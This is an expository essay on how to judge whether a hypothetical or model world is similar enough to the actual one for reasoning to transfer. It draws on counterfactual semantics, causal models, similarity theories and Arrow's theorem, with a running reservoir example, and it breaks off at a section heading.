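# When a hypothetical world is similar enough to ours, and what it means for a world to stay the same

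## Worlds, states, laws and the question of transfer

A hypothetical world is a complete way things might be, which someone compares with the actual world. People often use hypothetical worlds to reason about the actual one. Engineers simulate a flood in a valley before they build a dam there, and doctors prescribe a drug to a patient because it helped other people in a trial. In both cases, someone uses a model built for one world to answer a question about another. This is transfer if the question is definite and there is a stated limit on how wrong the answer may be. Transfer works when the two worlds are similar enough and the world in question stays the same while people rely on the answer, though "stays the same" can mean several things.

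The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* starts with a woman, Anne, sitting at her desk. Her situation is part of a larger one, the house, which is part of a city, a planet and a galaxy. The actual world is the situation that includes all the others. Each complete way things could have gone differently is another possible world. A story that moves Anne's desk to the next room and leaves everything else unspecified fits a vast number of worlds.

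Philosophers have long disagreed about what these worlds are. David Lewis held that they exist just as concretely as this one, each cut off from the rest in space, time and causation. Butterfield (2026), in *The Multiverse*, defends this view as coherent but concedes that almost no philosopher believes it. Butterfield adds, as Lewis did, that much more cautious accounts of possible worlds still allow most of their uses. A cautious user can work with toy universes, such as two point particles alone in Newtonian space. Practical models are toy universes too. They leave out nearly everything, and people build them to predict what will happen, work out what would have happened, and find out what an action would do.

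### What would have happened

A counterfactual is a sentence of the form "if A had been, C would have been". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the standard pair of examples to show how it differs from an ordinary "if". "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is safe to assert, because somebody certainly shot Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would've" is a much bolder claim, which is false if no second assassin was waiting.

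Whether a counterfactual is true depends on more than whether its parts are true. Janis Joplin is dead, so she neither metabolizes food nor drives a Mercedes-Benz. If she were alive today, she would metabolize food but, given what she thought of consumerism, would not drive a Mercedes-Benz. To judge such sentences, people have to consider a world in which she is alive. In 1964, Todd described this as replacing the actual world with a hypothetical one that we suppose to be as much like it as possible. Later philosophers developed this idea of likeness into rankings of worlds by their closeness to the actual one.

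Goodman raised a difficulty with "as much like as possible" in 1947. If someone had struck this match, it would have lit, but if someone had struck it in a room without oxygen, it would not have. Anyone who accepts the first claim assumes that the hypothetical world keeps the oxygen, the dry match, the still air and the laws of chemistry. We cannot simply list the facts that carry over, because whether a fact does can depend on another counterfactual. Suppose a careful person guards against fires and will strike the match only if it is wet. The match is in fact dry, but its dryness does not carry over, because if it had been struck, it would have been wet and would not have lit. So the instruction "change this and keep everything else the same" is incomplete until someone says which things to keep.

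### State, course and laws

Physics offers a way to divide what can stay the same about a world into its state, its course and its laws. A state is how a world is at one moment. Butterfield explains that six numbers are enough to give the state of a single point particle, three for its position and three for its momentum. A course is the sequence of states a world passes through over time, including future states. Laws, or mechanisms, are the rules by which each state follows from what precedes it.

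The usual definition of determinism uses the concepts of world, state and law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines a world as deterministic if its state at one time, together with natural law, settles what happens afterward. If chance plays a part, two worlds with the same laws and the same state today can differ tomorrow.

A reservoir makes this concrete. Each day it loses a tenth of its water and a river brings in 10 units, so if $L_t$ is the level on day $t$,

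$$L_{t+1} = 0.9\,L_t + 10.$$

At a level of 100, the reservoir loses 10 units a day and gains 10, so it stays at 100. At 60 it loses only 6 and gains 10, so it rises to 64, then 67.6, then 70.84. Each day the gap between the level and 100 shrinks by a tenth. The river's flow and the outlet stay the same throughout this rise. If the inflow stops when the reservoir is at 100, the level falls to 90 the next day and to 81 the day after.

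The reservoir that went from 60 to 70.84 has changed its state but kept the same laws, and it is on the course it was already going to follow. The reservoir whose inflow was cut off is the opposite case. At the moment of the cut, its state is still 100, the same as that of a reservoir with the river running, but its rule and its future are different.

Worlds that follow the same course can still have different laws. A neighbouring reservoir that loses a fifth of its water each day and receives 20 units also stays at 100 if it starts there, so a century of readings at that level would not distinguish it from the original. But if both start at 60, the neighbour rises to 68 after a day and the original to 64.

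Philosophers who accept the account of laws that Lewis and John Earman defended would object here. They take laws to be the best summary of everything that ever happens, so two whole worlds with the same complete course must have the same laws. A universe containing only a reservoir that sits at 100 forever would have one very simple law. The opposing view takes laws to be what makes events happen, so two worlds could have different laws even if the difference never showed in what happened. This disagreement matters little for actual reservoirs, because they belong to a larger world where the two outlets have different widths and the two rivers carry different amounts of water, and both views can take those facts into account.

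However, the state of a system inside a larger world never settles the system's future by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on determinism gives the example of Mary, who goes outside at night and lingers because a bright blue star catches her eye. A complete description of the solar system a month earlier would not have included that light, which was still on its way from Sirius. Jenann Ismael has argued that even a description of the entire world needs the rider "and nothing else", to rule out anything left off the list that could interfere. Butterfield treats a whole world as closed by definition, with nothing outside it that could interfere. A reservoir can be affected from outside, so a level of 60 today means 64 tomorrow only if nobody interferes, for example by opening a second outlet overnight. The condition "nobody interferes" can be read in more than one way.

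### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation for how the others produce it. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and their equations just give those values. An intervention sets one variable from outside, overriding its usual equation, and leaves the other equations unchanged.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates both with a gas grill. The gas level equals the knob setting (0 to 3) if the gas is connected, and zero otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and how well the meat cooks equals the flame if there is meat on the grill. If someone connects the gas, turns the knob to 3, presses the igniter and puts the meat on, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. If someone instead intervenes to set the flame to 1 regardless of the gas (the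 entry suggests using kerosene and a match), the meat comes out rare. The gas level is still 3, because the effects of the intervention run forward to the meat and never back to the gas or the knob.

This gives a definite answer to "if the flame had been low, how would the meat have been?" while keeping every equation except the one for the flame. Goodman's difficulty partly remains, because somebody had to write the equations, and they hold only against a background the model omits, such as enough oxygen to feed a flame. Christopher Hitchcock and James Woodward, two of the philosophers who have done most with these models, take the equations themselves to be basic counterfactual claims. The model organizes Goodman's background without explaining it in other terms, which is enough for most practical purposes as long as the equations are right.

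Suppose a crew intervenes on the reservoir once, pumping it down from 100 to 60 on Monday. Sunday's level no longer determines Monday's, but the rule for Tuesday still holds and gives 64. The intervention changes the reservoir's state and course but not its laws.

Cutting off the river is less clear-cut. If the 10 in the equation is a fixed part of the rule, then the cut changes the laws. A modeller could instead make the inflow a variable of its own:

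$$L_{t+1} = 0.9\,L_t + I_t, \qquad I_t = 10.$$

Now the cut is an intervention that sets $I_t$ to 0, and the equation for the level doesn't change. If the model also includes the farmer upstream who diverted the river, and his reasons, the cut becomes an event in a larger system whose laws never changed. The ditch and the missing water are the same in each case, so whether "the laws stayed the same" depends partly on what the modeller chose to include.

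### A world with an agent in it

The farmer and the pumping crew are agents, and the standard model of a world in which an agent acts step by step is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for taking each action in each state, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the present state and the action taken. "Markov" means that, once the present state and action are given, nothing earlier affects these probabilities. The transition function serves as the world's laws.

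A policy is a rule for choosing actions: for each state, it gives the probability of taking each action. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. How much less is up to the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

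where $\pi$ is the policy, $s$ the starting state, and $r(s_t, a_t)$ the reward at step $t$.

The no-op is the action that stands for doing nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), a paper on artificial agents that disrupt their surroundings, defines it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

Suppose the reservoir has an operator who can either leave the gate alone (the no-op) or release 5 extra units. From 100, the no-op leads to 100 and the release to 95. From 60, the no-op leads to 64 and the release to 59. The operator earns a reward of 1 on every day the level is above 90, and the discount factor is 0.95. Under the policy of always choosing the no-op, a level of 100 has a value of 20, while a level of 60 has a value of about 9.75 because the water takes fourteen days to climb past 90.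 The laws and the policy are the same in both cases, so the difference in value comes entirely from the starting state.

Doing nothing when the reservoir is at 60 also does not keep it there. So anyone who wants to measure what the operator changed has to choose which undisturbed world, or baseline, to compare with.

### Similar enough for what, and the same in which sense

Suppose an engineer has fitted the equation to the original reservoir and wants to use it on the neighbour, which loses a fifth and gains 20. When the neighbour is at 100, the equation predicts the next day's level exactly. When it is at 60, the equation predicts 64, but the actual level will be 68. That error doesn't matter if the town only needs to know whether there will be at least 50 units tomorrow, but it is too large if the turbines need the level to within 1 unit. Both uses involve the same two reservoirs, so whether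 the reservoirs are similar enough depends on how the prediction will be used.

Or suppose a contractor borrows the original reservoir at a level of 60 and promises to leave it as it was. If the promise is about the state, the contractor must release 4 extra units every day, forever, to stop the water rising. If it is about the course, the contractor must leave the gate alone and let the level climb to 64 and beyond. If it is only about the laws, the contractor can empty the reservoir on Monday, leaving it with 10 units on Tuesday, and still keep the promise, because the river and the outlet are unchanged.

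Anyone who reasons from one world to another should say for what purpose the two are similar enough, and anyone who undertakes to leave a world unchanged should say in what sense it will stay the same.

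## How overall similarity is built from shared features

A natural way to compare two worlds is to list what they have in common. On this approach, the more they share, the more similar they are, and if they share enough, a model of one should work for the other. Nelson Goodman, who raised the difficulty about the struck match, argued in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972) that this idea fails when anyone tries to make it exact. The essay was also published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (Goodman, 2020).

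### Goodman's case against counting

If sharing one property were enough to make two things similar, everything would be similar to everything else, and it would be pointless to say so. Even a reservoir and a violin share the property of being heavier than a feather. Requiring similar things to share all their properties would make nothing similar to anything else, because no two things do.

Goodman objected to the obvious compromise, which is to call one pair more similar than another if it has more properties in common. He argued that every pair has the same number in common, taking a property to be just a class of things. In a universe that contains only three reservoirs, R, A and B, R and A share two classes, {R, A} and {R, A, B}. R and B also share two, {R, B} and {R, A, B}. In a universe of $n$ things, any two share exactly $2^{n-2}$ classes, because each of the other $n-2$ things can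 be either in the class or out of it. If the universe is infinite, every pair shares infinitely many.

Most people will object that "being R or A" is not a real property, while "losing a tenth of its water each day" is. But this objection requires a way to tell which properties are real. Quine (1969) thought this task unpromising and concluded that defining similarity by shared properties only replaces one problem with another. Goodman considered adding up the importance of the shared properties instead of counting them, but he argued that importance changes with the context and with people's interests. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the owner about where they are going. Similarly, if two glasses hold clear liquids and a third holds a red one, the two clear ones look most alike. But if the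 clear liquids are water and hydrochloric acid, and the red one is water with vegetable dye, a thirsty person will group the two glasses of water together.

Saying in what respect two things are similar removes the ambiguity, but Goodman thought it also makes the word "similar" redundant. "The two reservoirs are similar in losing a tenth of their water each day" just means that both lose a tenth of their water each day. He contrasted this with motion. "The train is moving" is incomplete until someone says relative to what, but the word "moving" is still needed after that.

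Another of Goodman's strictures concerns prediction. He was certain that the future will be like the past, because it will be like it in some way. If a set of measurements lies on a straight line, a new point on the line continues that pattern, but a point well off the line also continues a pattern, because some curve passes through it and all the earlier points. In the same way, someone who knows only that two worlds are similar can't predict anything about one from the other.

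Goodman's counting argument depends on treating every class as a property, which few people who compare reservoirs need to accept. His point about context is harder to reject but less damaging, because he granted that judgements of similarity are perfectly definite in a given context, and a question about transfer supplies a context. He established that anyone who calls two worlds similar overall must list the respects they are comparing and explain how much each one counts.

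### Tversky's contrast model

The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a formula that included both. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), he doubted that similarity behaves like distance, although most psychologists at the time represented objects as points in a space and took dissimilarity to be the distance between them. If one point is close to a second and the second is close to a third, the first and third cannot be very far apart. But Jamaica was similar to Cuba because it was nearby, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, while Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all.

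Tversky described each object by a set of features instead. Let $A$ be the features of object $a$ and $B$ the features of object $b$. In his contrast model, the similarity of $a$ to $b$ is

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A).$$

Here $A \cap B$ is the set of features that $a$ and $b$ share, $A - B$ is the set only $a$ has, and $B - A$ is the set only $b$ has. The function $f$ measures how salient a set of features is, and $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights of zero or more. Only common features matter when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are zero, and only differences matter when $\theta$ is zero.

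Tversky derived this formula from assumptions about how people rank pairs of objects by similarity. The simplest is that adding a feature two objects share, or removing a feature only one of them has, makes them more similar. For example, the letter E is more like F than like I because it shares more lines with F.

The formula also allows $a$ to be more similar to $b$ than $b$ is to $a$, which distance never does. Subtracting one direction from the other gives

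$$S(a,b) - S(b,a) = (\alpha - \beta)\,\bigl[f(B - A) - f(A - B)\bigr].$$

Tversky expected people to concentrate on the subject of a comparison, the $a$ in "how similar is $a$ to $b$?", which makes $\alpha$ larger than $\beta$. If so, a less prominent thing should seem more similar to a prominent one than the other way round. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights of the features North Korea and China share total 5, those of the features only North Korea has total 2, and those of the features only China has total 6. If $\theta$ is 1, $\alpha$ is 0.8 and $\beta$ is 0.2, North Korea's similarity to China is 2.2, and China's similarity to North Korea is −0.2.

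To test the idea, Tversky gave Israeli college students 21 pairs of countries in which one country was more prominent than the other. Of 69 students, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. For all 21 pairs, most students put the less prominent country first. That could be just a habit of speech, so two further groups of 77 rated the similarity of the same pairs on a 20-point scale, with the order of the countries reversed between the groups. On average, students gave higher ratings when the less prominent country was the subject. The effect also appeared without ratings, in an experiment with letters flashed on a screen for about a millisecond. People mistook a letter for another that contained all its lines (an F for an E, say) 17.1 per cent of the time, and made the reverse mistake 12.4 per cent of the time.

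Feature lists can also predict similarity ratings. Tversky had 40 people list the features of 12 vehicles, from buses to sleds, and 48 others rate how similar the vehicles were. The ratings correlated 0.68 with the number of common features and −0.36 with the number of distinctive features.

These experiments are good evidence of how people judge similarity, but they don't show that those judgments are correct or that a forecast for one country would hold in another. The model also leaves out the step that worried Goodman. Tversky applies his formula to a short list of relevant features, which he says people first draw up from everything they know about an object. Poth (2023), in *Same but Different*, objects that Tversky never explains how people choose these features, and that his weights are flexible enough to fit almost any result. She proposes that a rational judge would favour features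 that are rare and that vary a lot from one context to another, because they carry the most information. This puts some limits on the list, but a feature such as the dam's colour could be rare and variable and still have no bearing on what an engineer wants to know.

### Models and their targets

A model can fail to match the world by including something the world lacks or by leaving out something the world has. Tversky's formula has a separate term for each kind of mismatch, which makes it useful beyond the psychology of judgement. Weisberg (2012), in *Getting Serious About Similarity*, adapts it to compare a model with its target, the real system it is supposed to represent.

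His example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which dimes and nickels on a chessboard stand for two groups of residents. A coin stays where it is if at least 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square. From a random start, the coins end up in segregated clusters, although the rule requires only a minority of similar neighbours. Philadelphia also has segregated neighbourhoods, but it isn't a regular grid, and its residents do not all follow one simple rule.

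Weisberg therefore separates a system's mechanisms from its attributes, which are its states and the changes between them. The clusters are attributes and the rule for moving is a mechanism. With subscripts $a$ for attributes and $m$ for mechanisms, $M$ for the model's features and $T$ for the target's, and bars for the number of features in a set, the simplest version of his measure is

$$S(m,t) = \frac{|M_a \cap T_a| + |M_m \cap T_m|}{|M_a \cap T_a| + |M_m \cap T_m| + |M_a - T_a| + |M_m - T_m| + |T_a - M_a| + |T_m - M_m|}.$$

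The score is 1 if the model and target share every feature on the list and 0 if they share none. Modellers can weight each term separately and give extra weight to features they consider special.

The weights depend on what the modeller is trying to do. Someone who wants a complete replica needs the whole fraction to be close to 1. Schelling wanted to show how segregation could possibly arise, and for that purpose Weisberg keeps only two terms:

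$$\frac{|M_a \cap T_a|}{|M_a \cap T_a| + |M_a - T_a|}.$$

The two reservoirs that both stay at 100 show how far apart these scores can be. If we treat the neighbour as a model of the original and list one attribute (a steady level of 100) and two mechanisms (the share lost each day and the inflow), they share the attribute but neither mechanism. Each unshared mechanism counts twice, once for the neighbour's version and once for the original's, so the full score is 1/5. The how-possibly score is 1. That measure is very lenient because it doesn't penalise a model for missing attributes of the target, so a model that gets one attribute right and has no others also scores 1.

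Wendy Parker criticised this account in 2015, and Khosrowi (2018), in *Getting Serious about Shared Features*, reports her objections and adds to them. One of Parker's objections was that Weisberg conflated three questions: why successful models succeed, how models generally relate to their targets, and what scientists base their judgements of similarity on. Weisberg replied that his account addresses all three. That would be hard for one formula to do, since a whole profession could agree that a model is similar to its target and its predictions could still fail. Only the question about success matters for transfer.

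Parker also asked what it means for a model and its target to share a feature. Suppose a modelled reservoir loses 10 per cent of its water a day and the real one loses 11. If sharing a feature means being identical in that respect, the two reservoirs do not share a rate of loss. We would have to invent an odd feature for them to share, such as "loses an amount within one percentage point of the true rate". Weisberg answered that quantities need only fall within some range of each other to count as shared.

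Khosrowi accepts that this is better than identity but thinks it raises new problems. Some features, such as whether the people in an economic model have rational preferences, aren't quantities. And someone has to set the range. Engineers who test a scale model of an aeroplane in a wind tunnel may know how exact its shape has to be. Economists who simulate a stock market with artificial traders have no theory that specifies how accurate the traders' learning speed must be, and finding out is part of the simulation's purpose. Weisberg could reply that some range is close enough, even if nobody knows what it is. But if "close enough" just means "close enough for the model to succeed", then saying that models succeed because they share features explains nothing.

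One feature's range can also depend on others. Khosrowi points out that a perfectly accurate learning speed in a market model won't make up for traders with absurd attitudes to risk. Similarly, whether a reservoir model's loss rate is close enough can depend on the water level. With an inflow of 10 and a level of 60, a model that assumes a 10 per cent loss predicts 64 for the next day, while a reservoir that loses 11 per cent reaches 63.4. That prediction is accurate enough for turbines that need the level to within 1 unit. At a level of 200, the same two rates give 190 and 188, so the prediction is too far off.

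We could say instead that features are shared when they are sufficiently similar. Khosrowi thinks this is often the natural description for mechanisms and for vague qualities such as shape, but it explains similarity in terms of similarity. He proposes reversing Weisberg's account, so that models succeed by sharing features, and sharing can mean identity, closeness, similarity or a match of structure, depending on the feature and the purpose. He claims only that this may partly resolve the circularity. It is still an improvement, because modellers have to state what counts as a match for each feature, and others can then check whether that standard suits the purpose.

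### How the weights decide the answer

Suppose we know which features match but not how much weight each should get. An engineer wants to test a new water-release schedule on another reservoir before using it on the town's. She compares the reservoirs by climate, population served, and seepage rate, the share of the water that leaks into the ground each day. Candidate A matches the town's reservoir in climate and population but not in seepage rate. Candidate B matches it only in seepage rate.

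Tversky also discussed a ratio version of his model, in which scores run from 0 to 1:

$$S(a,b) = \frac{f(A \cap B)}{f(A \cap B) + \alpha f(A - B) + \beta f(B - A)}.$$

Every mismatch here appears twice, since each reservoir has a value that the other lacks. Setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to one half makes it count once. If all three respects have a weight of 1, the scores are

$$S_A = \frac{2}{2 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12} = \frac23, \qquad S_B = \frac{1}{1 + 1 + 1} = \frac13.$$

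Now suppose seepage has a weight of 4 and the other two keep a weight of 1:

$$S_A = \frac{2}{2 + 2 + 2} = \frac13, \qquad S_B = \frac{4}{4 + 1 + 1} = \frac23.$$

The scores have swapped, though the reservoirs have not changed. The candidates tie when seepage has a weight of 2, and B scores higher whenever the weight of seepage is greater than the combined weight of climate and population.

Using equal weights doesn't avoid the choice, because whoever writes the list of features has already chosen some of the weights. Suppose the engineer had divided seepage into four entries, for leaks through the bed, the banks, the dam and the foundations, and B matched on all of them. With a weight of 1 for each entry, B would again score 2/3 and A 1/3. If the engineer has a definite prediction to make, that task can determine the weights, but people who speak of overall similarity often have no such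 task in mind.

### Combining rankings without weights

Someone who distrusts weights might try instead to rank the candidates in each respect, from most to least similar, and then combine the rankings. This is easy if one candidate ranks first in every respect, but usually none does.

The simplest rule says that one thing is more similar to you than another if it is more similar in most respects. *It Simply Does Not Add Up* (Morreau 2010) shows that this rule can fail to pick out a most similar thing. Suppose three people, Alfie, Bozo and Coco, are ranked from most to least similar to you. The order is Alfie, Bozo, Coco in one respect; Bozo, Coco, Alfie in a second; and Coco, Alfie, Bozo in a third. Alfie beats Bozo in two of the three respects, Bozo beats Coco in two, and Coco beats Alfie in two. By the majority rule, each of them is less like you than one of the others, so none of them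 is the most like you.

The trouble goes beyond majorities. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings into a single ranking meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Morreau, and independently Kroedel and Huber (2013), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, put respects of similarity in the place of voters and possible worlds in the place of candidates. The overall ranking must be complete and consistent, so that if one world is closer than a second and the second is closer than a third, the first is closer than the third. Kroedel and Huber state four further conditions:

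- **Weak Pareto:** if one world is closer to the actual world than another in every respect, it is closer overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** how two worlds compare overall depends only on how those two compare in each respect, wherever any third world stands.
- **Unrestricted domain:** the method works for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no single respect in which being closer always guarantees being closer overall.

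If there are at least three worlds, no method satisfies all four conditions. The proof that Morreau adapts starts with a world that is last in every respect and moves it to first place in one respect after another. By Pareto, it starts last overall and ends first. It can never be strictly between two other worlds along the way. Suppose it were, with world C ahead of it and world A behind. The moving world is either first or last in each respect, so we could rearrange the rankings to put A ahead of C in every respect without changing how either compares with the moving world. By independence, C would still be ahead of the moving world and the moving world ahead of A, so C would be ahead of A overall. But by Pareto, A would be ahead of C, which is a contradiction. The moving world must therefore go from last to first overall in a single step, when its place changes in one particular respect.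 A similar argument shows that this respect is a dictator.

One response is to accept a dictator, a single respect of similarity that overrides all the others. Anyone who ranks the respects in strict order of priority accepts one, and Lewis did something like this for certain counterfactuals. Kroedel and Huber find that absurd as a general rule. If noses were the dictator, a man with a nose like Caesar's would be more like Caesar overall than Pompey was, whatever else was true of him.

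Another response is to doubt the unrestricted domain condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* reports an argument of this kind by Susan Hurley about moral values. Unlike a voter, who can change her mind about the candidates, a criterion ranks any given options in only one way. Seepage rates also rank any given worlds in only one way. But a general method for comparing worlds has to handle many different sets of worlds, so many combinations of rankings will come up even if each set has only one combination.

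Kroedel and Huber's example casts doubt on the independence condition. A department is hiring on the strength of publications. Alice, who gets the job, has one book and 40 articles. Brenda has no book and 40 articles, and Charlotte has one book and no articles. If Alice had declined, Brenda would have got the offer, because her record is closer to Alice's. Now suppose Alice and Brenda have only 2 articles each. Charlotte's record is then closer to Alice's. But in both cases Charlotte is closer to Alice in books and Brenda is closer in articles, so a method that uses only these rankings must give the same answer both times.

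A method that uses numbers does not. Kroedel and Huber give each world $w$ a rank $r_i(w)$ in each respect $i$, with 0 for the most similar and higher numbers for the less similar, and add the ranks up with weights $m_i$:

$$r(w) = m_1 r_1(w) + \dots + m_n r_n(w) - \text{MIN},$$

where MIN is whatever makes the lowest total 0. If a book counts for anything from 3 to 39 articles, this gives the right answer in both cases. So if we can measure similarities on comparable scales, we can drop independence in the form that allows only rankings. A numerical version can stay, in which the comparison of two worlds depends only on the numbers for those two. Numerical versions of the other three conditions hold as well.

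The scales do have to be comparable. Morreau proves that scoring each respect numerically doesn't help if each scale has its own arbitrary unit and zero, as the Celsius scale does. We could then stretch any gap between two worlds to match any other. A gap of 2 articles and a gap of 40 would carry the same information, and the difference between the two hiring cases would disappear. The economist Amartya Sen had found the same for voters, since knowing how strong each person's preferences are doesn't help unless we can compare that strength between people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, grades such as "good" and "poor" can also avoid Arrow's result without exact measurement, for example by ranking options by their median grade. But this too works only if the grades have a common meaning, so that "good" for climate is as good as "good" for seepage.

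Morreau doubts that a gain in similarity in one respect can generally be weighed against a loss in another. If someone who resembles you puts on a little weight, Morreau thinks there isn't even a rough answer to how much closer to your temperature he must get to make up for it. Kroedel and Huber think there is an answer, though a vague one. If the person was much hotter than you and gained a kilogram, he would need to cool only a little, but if he gained a hundred, he would need to cool far more. They are probably right that people can rule out extreme rates of exchange, but that still leaves a wide range in the middle, and they concede that it is hard to say whether ten articles make up for a book.

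The engineer is better off, because seepage and population both take water out of her reservoir. Suppose every thousand people use half a unit a day. When the reservoir holds 100 units, one extra percentage point of seepage removes 1 unit a day, as much as 2,000 extra people would use. When it holds 60, the extra point removes 0.6 units a day, as much as 1,200 extra people would use.

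## Closest possible worlds and how they are ranked

The engineer could set her weights because she knew what she wanted to predict. Philosophers who study counterfactuals also rank worlds, but they want a ranking that works for every counterfactual. Since about 1970, most of them have followed Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who held that "if A had been, C would have been" is true if C is true in the closest worlds where A is true (the closest A-worlds, for short).

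### What makes a counterfactual true

In 1928 Frank Ramsey suggested a way to judge an "if": add A to what you believe, and argue from there about C. Stalnaker (1968) turned this test for belief into a condition for truth by putting a possible world in place of the stock of beliefs. A selection function $f$ takes a world $w$ and a supposition $A$, and gives the A-world most like $w$. Then

$$\text{"if } A \text{ were true, } C \text{ would be true" holds at } w \iff C \text{ is true at } f(w, A).$$

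If A is impossible, there is no world to select, and the counterfactual counts as true whatever C is.

In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) says that when A is possible, the counterfactual "if A were true, C would be true" holds if and only if some world where A and C are both true is more similar to ours, overall, than any world where A is true and C is false. This condition doesn't require a single closest world.

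Suppose the reservoir is at 100 and the operator leaves the gate alone. On Lewis's account, "If the operator had released 5 units, the level would be 95" is true if some world with that release and a level of 95 is closer to ours than every world with that release and a different level. A world where a cloudburst happens to refill the reservoir at the same moment is further away because it departs from ours for no reason.

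Both conditions account for Goodman's match, because worlds where someone strikes it in a room without oxygen are further from ours than worlds where someone strikes it with oxygen present. So "if A, then C" can be true while "if A and B, then C" is false, which is how people use counterfactuals.

That success is weaker support for ranking worlds by similarity than it seems. Hájek (2025), in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, points out that it comes entirely from considering only the worlds ranked first. Ranking worlds by smelliness, or putting the least similar ones first, would produce the same logic. Defenders of a similarity ranking have to show that it gives the right answers about particular counterfactuals.

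### Centering, uniqueness and the limit assumption

Centering requires every world to be closer to itself than any other world is. *Ordering Semantics*, a later paper by Lewis, builds it into the definition of an ordering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Constraints on Similarity* shows why we need something like it. From "If George were caught, he would face years in prison" and "George is caught", we can infer that he faces years in prison. This inference works only if the actual world, where he is caught, is among the closest worlds where that happens.

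A weaker rule, which lets other worlds tie with the actual one, is enough for the George example. Full centering, which rules out such ties, also makes the counterfactual "if A, then C" true whenever A and C are both true. If George wore a green hat on the day the police caught him, then "if George wore a green hat, the police would catch him" is true, even if the hat had nothing to do with his capture. For this reason, some philosophers accept only the weaker rule.

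Uniqueness is the assumption that there is never more than one closest A-world. Stalnaker accepted it and Lewis did not. Suppose the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots. A unique closest world would determine whether both would have been French or both Italian, though nothing seems to favour either country. Uniqueness would also erase the difference between "would" and "might", if "might" means that C is true in some of the closest worlds. Stalnaker replied that it is vague which world is closest, just as it can be vague whether a patch of colour is red, so "they would both have been French" is neither true nor false. He took "if A, might C" to mean that, for all we know, "if A, would C" is true.

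The limit assumption says that there is always at least one closest A-world. Lewis's counterexample asks us to suppose that a line one inch long had been longer than an inch. A world where it is 1.1 inches long is closer than one where it is 1.2, a world where it is 1.01 is closer still, and so on, so no world is closest. Lewis's comparative condition was designed to work without a closest world, but Hájek shows that it gives absurd results in such cases. On Lewis's account, it is true that if the line had been longer than an inch, it would have been shorter than 1½ inches. The same is true for 1⅓ inches, and for $1 + 1/n$ inches for each positive whole number $n$. Yet no length over an inch is shorter than all of these.

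Stalnaker answered, more practically, that in most conversations nobody cares about differences below some threshold, perhaps a millimetre, so all the worlds within a millimetre of the limit count as equally close. This seems right, and it reconciles the two accounts. If we allow ties and assume a limit, the counterfactual "if A were true, C would be true" is true when C is true in all the closest A-worlds.

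### Nixon and the button

Lewis's early work ranked worlds by an intuitive sense of their overall likeness to ours, and in 1975 Kit Fine showed that this could not be right. The sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" may well be true. But a world where Nixon presses the button and the device fails is far more like ours than one where a holocaust follows. So if the closest world is the one most like ours, the sentence comes out false.

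Lewis agreed about ordinary likeness but denied that counterfactuals depend on it. He proposed to start from counterfactuals we already know to be true and work out which ranking would make them true. He assumed a deterministic world in which the missile system works perfectly, Nixon never presses the button, and no holocaust ever happens. He then compared four kinds of world in which Nixon does press it. In this comparison, a "miracle" is an event that breaks the laws of our world, but not those of the world where it happens.

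| World | Miracles | Match with ours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | One small: a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain | Perfect until just before he presses the button | Holocaust |
| No miracle | None | Never perfect, even in the remote past | Hard to say |
| Fizzle | Two small: the neurons, then the signal dies in the wire | Perfect before, approximate after | No holocaust |
| Cover-up | One small, then one enormous | Perfect before and again soon after | No holocaust |

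The no-miracle world differs from ours at every moment because, under determinism, two worlds that obey the same laws match either at every moment or at none. In the fizzle world, Nixon's fingerprint is on the button, the click is on his tape recorder, and light carrying his image is travelling into space. The cover-up world needs many separate miracles of different kinds to remove all these traces.

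The divergence world has to come out closest if the holocaust counterfactual is to be true. Lewis found that it does under these priorities, in descending order:

1. Avoid big, widespread and varied violations of law.
2. Make the region of space and time where the worlds match perfectly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters we care about a great deal.

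The divergence world ranks closer to ours than the cover-up world because it has no big miracle, and closer than the no-miracle world because it matches ours perfectly over a larger region. It also ranks closer than the fizzle world, which has a second small miracle that yields only approximate similarity to ours.

The list doesn't mention past or future, yet it implies that if Nixon had pressed the button, the past would have been the same and the future different. Lewis explained this by what he called an asymmetry of miracles: a small miracle is enough to make a world diverge from ours, but it takes a huge one to make it match ours again. He could have got the same result more simply by requiring that the closest worlds share our past until shortly before A and then follow our laws. He thought this rule worked well in ordinary cases but rejected it as a definition because it rules out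 time travel in advance and can't handle suppositions about no particular time, such as "if gravity went by the inverse cube of distance".

Lewis's reply answers Fine's objection. But he chose the priorities to fit the Nixon case, so that case is not evidence for them, and they have to be tested on other cases.

### Gretta's egg

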